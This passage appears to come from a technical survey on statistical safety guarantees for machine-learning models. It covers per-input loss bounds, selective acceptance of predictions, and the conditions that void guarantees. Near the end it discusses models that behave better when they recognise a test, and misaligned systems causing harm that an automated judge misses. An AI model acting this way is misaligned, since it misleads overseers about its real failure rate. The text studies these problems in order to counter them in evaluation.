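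### A guarantee on average and a guarantee for each case

If a tenth of patients are over 80, a bound that holds for 90% of cases may fail for all of them and hold for everyone else. The guarantee is then true on average but useless for the patients over 80. A doctor wants a bound that holds with 90% probability for the particular patient being treated.

Barreto, de Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Locus*, try to come close to this. For a fixed model, they compute an upper limit $U(x)$ on the loss for each input $x$:

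1. Use half of the calibration data to train a second model, which predicts the whole distribution of the first model's loss at each input.
2. For each case in the other half, find where the actual loss falls in the predicted distribution, as a rank from 0 to 1.
3. Find the 90th percentile of these ranks. If it is 0.94, say, let $U(x)$ be the 94th percentile of the predicted distribution at $x$.

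If the predicted distributions were perfect, the third step would give 0.90. The correction ensures that the loss is at most $U(x)$ in at least 90% of future cases, however bad the second model is. But this guarantee is again an average over inputs, and Barreto and colleagues prove that it holds at each input only as the calibration data grow without limit and the second model's predictions become accurate. Some assumption like this is hard to avoid, because a tester rarely sees the same patient twice. Language models are a partial exception, because a tester can sample many replies to one prompt.

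The limit $U(x)$ can still be informative. In one test on house prices, the model was wrong by \$187,830 about a house for which $U(x)$ was \$188,920. The estimated standard deviation of the price, a standard measure of uncertainty, was only \$17,150. This measured how much the prices of similar houses vary, but the error came from the model.

Barreto and colleagues also use $U(x)$ to decide which predictions to trust. If the largest acceptable loss is $t$, the system accepts a prediction when $U(x) \le t$ and flags it for review otherwise. At most 10% of all cases are then both accepted and have a loss above $t$. This does not guarantee that at most 10% of accepted cases have a loss above $t$. If the system accepts only 5% of cases, all of them could exceed $t$ without breaking the guarantee.

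In the experiments, about 30% of all losses exceeded $t$. The table shows medians over 30 runs for one version of the method.

| Data | Predictions accepted | Accepted predictions with a loss above $t$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wave energy | 52.9% | 2.3% |
| Superconductors | 34.6% | 3.0% |
| House prices | 14.0% | 4.9% |
| Airfoil noise | 2.6% | 7.1% |
| Concrete strength | 0.0% | 100% (in runs that accepted any) |

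Barreto and colleagues write that the rate of large losses among accepted predictions was close to the 10% target on nearly all of the 13 datasets. But on five of them, the median share of predictions accepted was zero, so there were hardly any accepted predictions from which to calculate that rate.

The score is more useful for ranking. With the cut-off set to accept about 70% of predictions, 19% of the accepted house prices had a loss above $t$. The figure was 27% with a cut-off based on the estimated variance of the price and 35% with an outlier detector, which did worse than accepting predictions at random. The score had little advantage on a dataset of school test scores, where all the methods were close to 29%.

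### What voids a guarantee

Every guarantee above assumes that the test cases and the future cases come from the same source. Chen and colleagues say that their guarantee may not hold if the prompts change, and suggest reweighting the ratings to match the new prompts, which requires knowing how the prompts have changed. If no kind of request becomes more than ten times as common, a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 stays below 1 in 1,000, by the same argument that links CVaR to changes in frequency. This bound does not cover new kinds of request. The guarantee also no longer applies once the model is updated, because the test measured the old version.

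Repeated tuning on one test set can make a model look safer than it is, and this is easy to miss. Suppose a team tries 100 versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000. Each version has a 5% chance of passing 30,000 tests without a failure. If their failures are independent, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one version passes, and the team may release it as proven safe. *Learn then Test* corrects for this when the team lists the candidates in advance. The correction does not cover a team that studies the failures, repairs the model and runs the same test again. That team needs a final test on new cases that nobody has used for anything else.

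A model that behaves better when it recognises a test breaks the assumption in another way, even if the test requests cover the same topics as real ones. Suppose it recognises 90% of 30,000 tests and never fails on those. Only the other 3,000 show how it behaves in ordinary use, so a result with no failures supports an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. The tester usually doesn't know what share of the tests the model recognises, and if it recognises all of them, running more won't help.

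More precise measurement does not solve this problem. Angell and colleagues' method would accurately estimate the probability of a harmful reply to a prompt that looks like a test, and extrapolation would carry the same error to larger numbers of requests. They also warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause harm that the judge fails to notice, in which case its results would look too good even on tests it did not recognise.

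It is better to remove the differences between testing and real use that a model could recognise. For a chatbot that answers single requests, a tester can replay a random sample of real requests with the instructions that the service normally adds, so that the model receives exactly what it would in use. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probabilities while a system is in service, which also makes changes in the requests less of a problem. Agents are harder to test this way because their surroundings have to respond to whatever they do, and a simulated inbox or file system may contain clues that it is not real. A tester can count how often an agent mentions that it might be in a test, but an agent may notice this without mentioning it.
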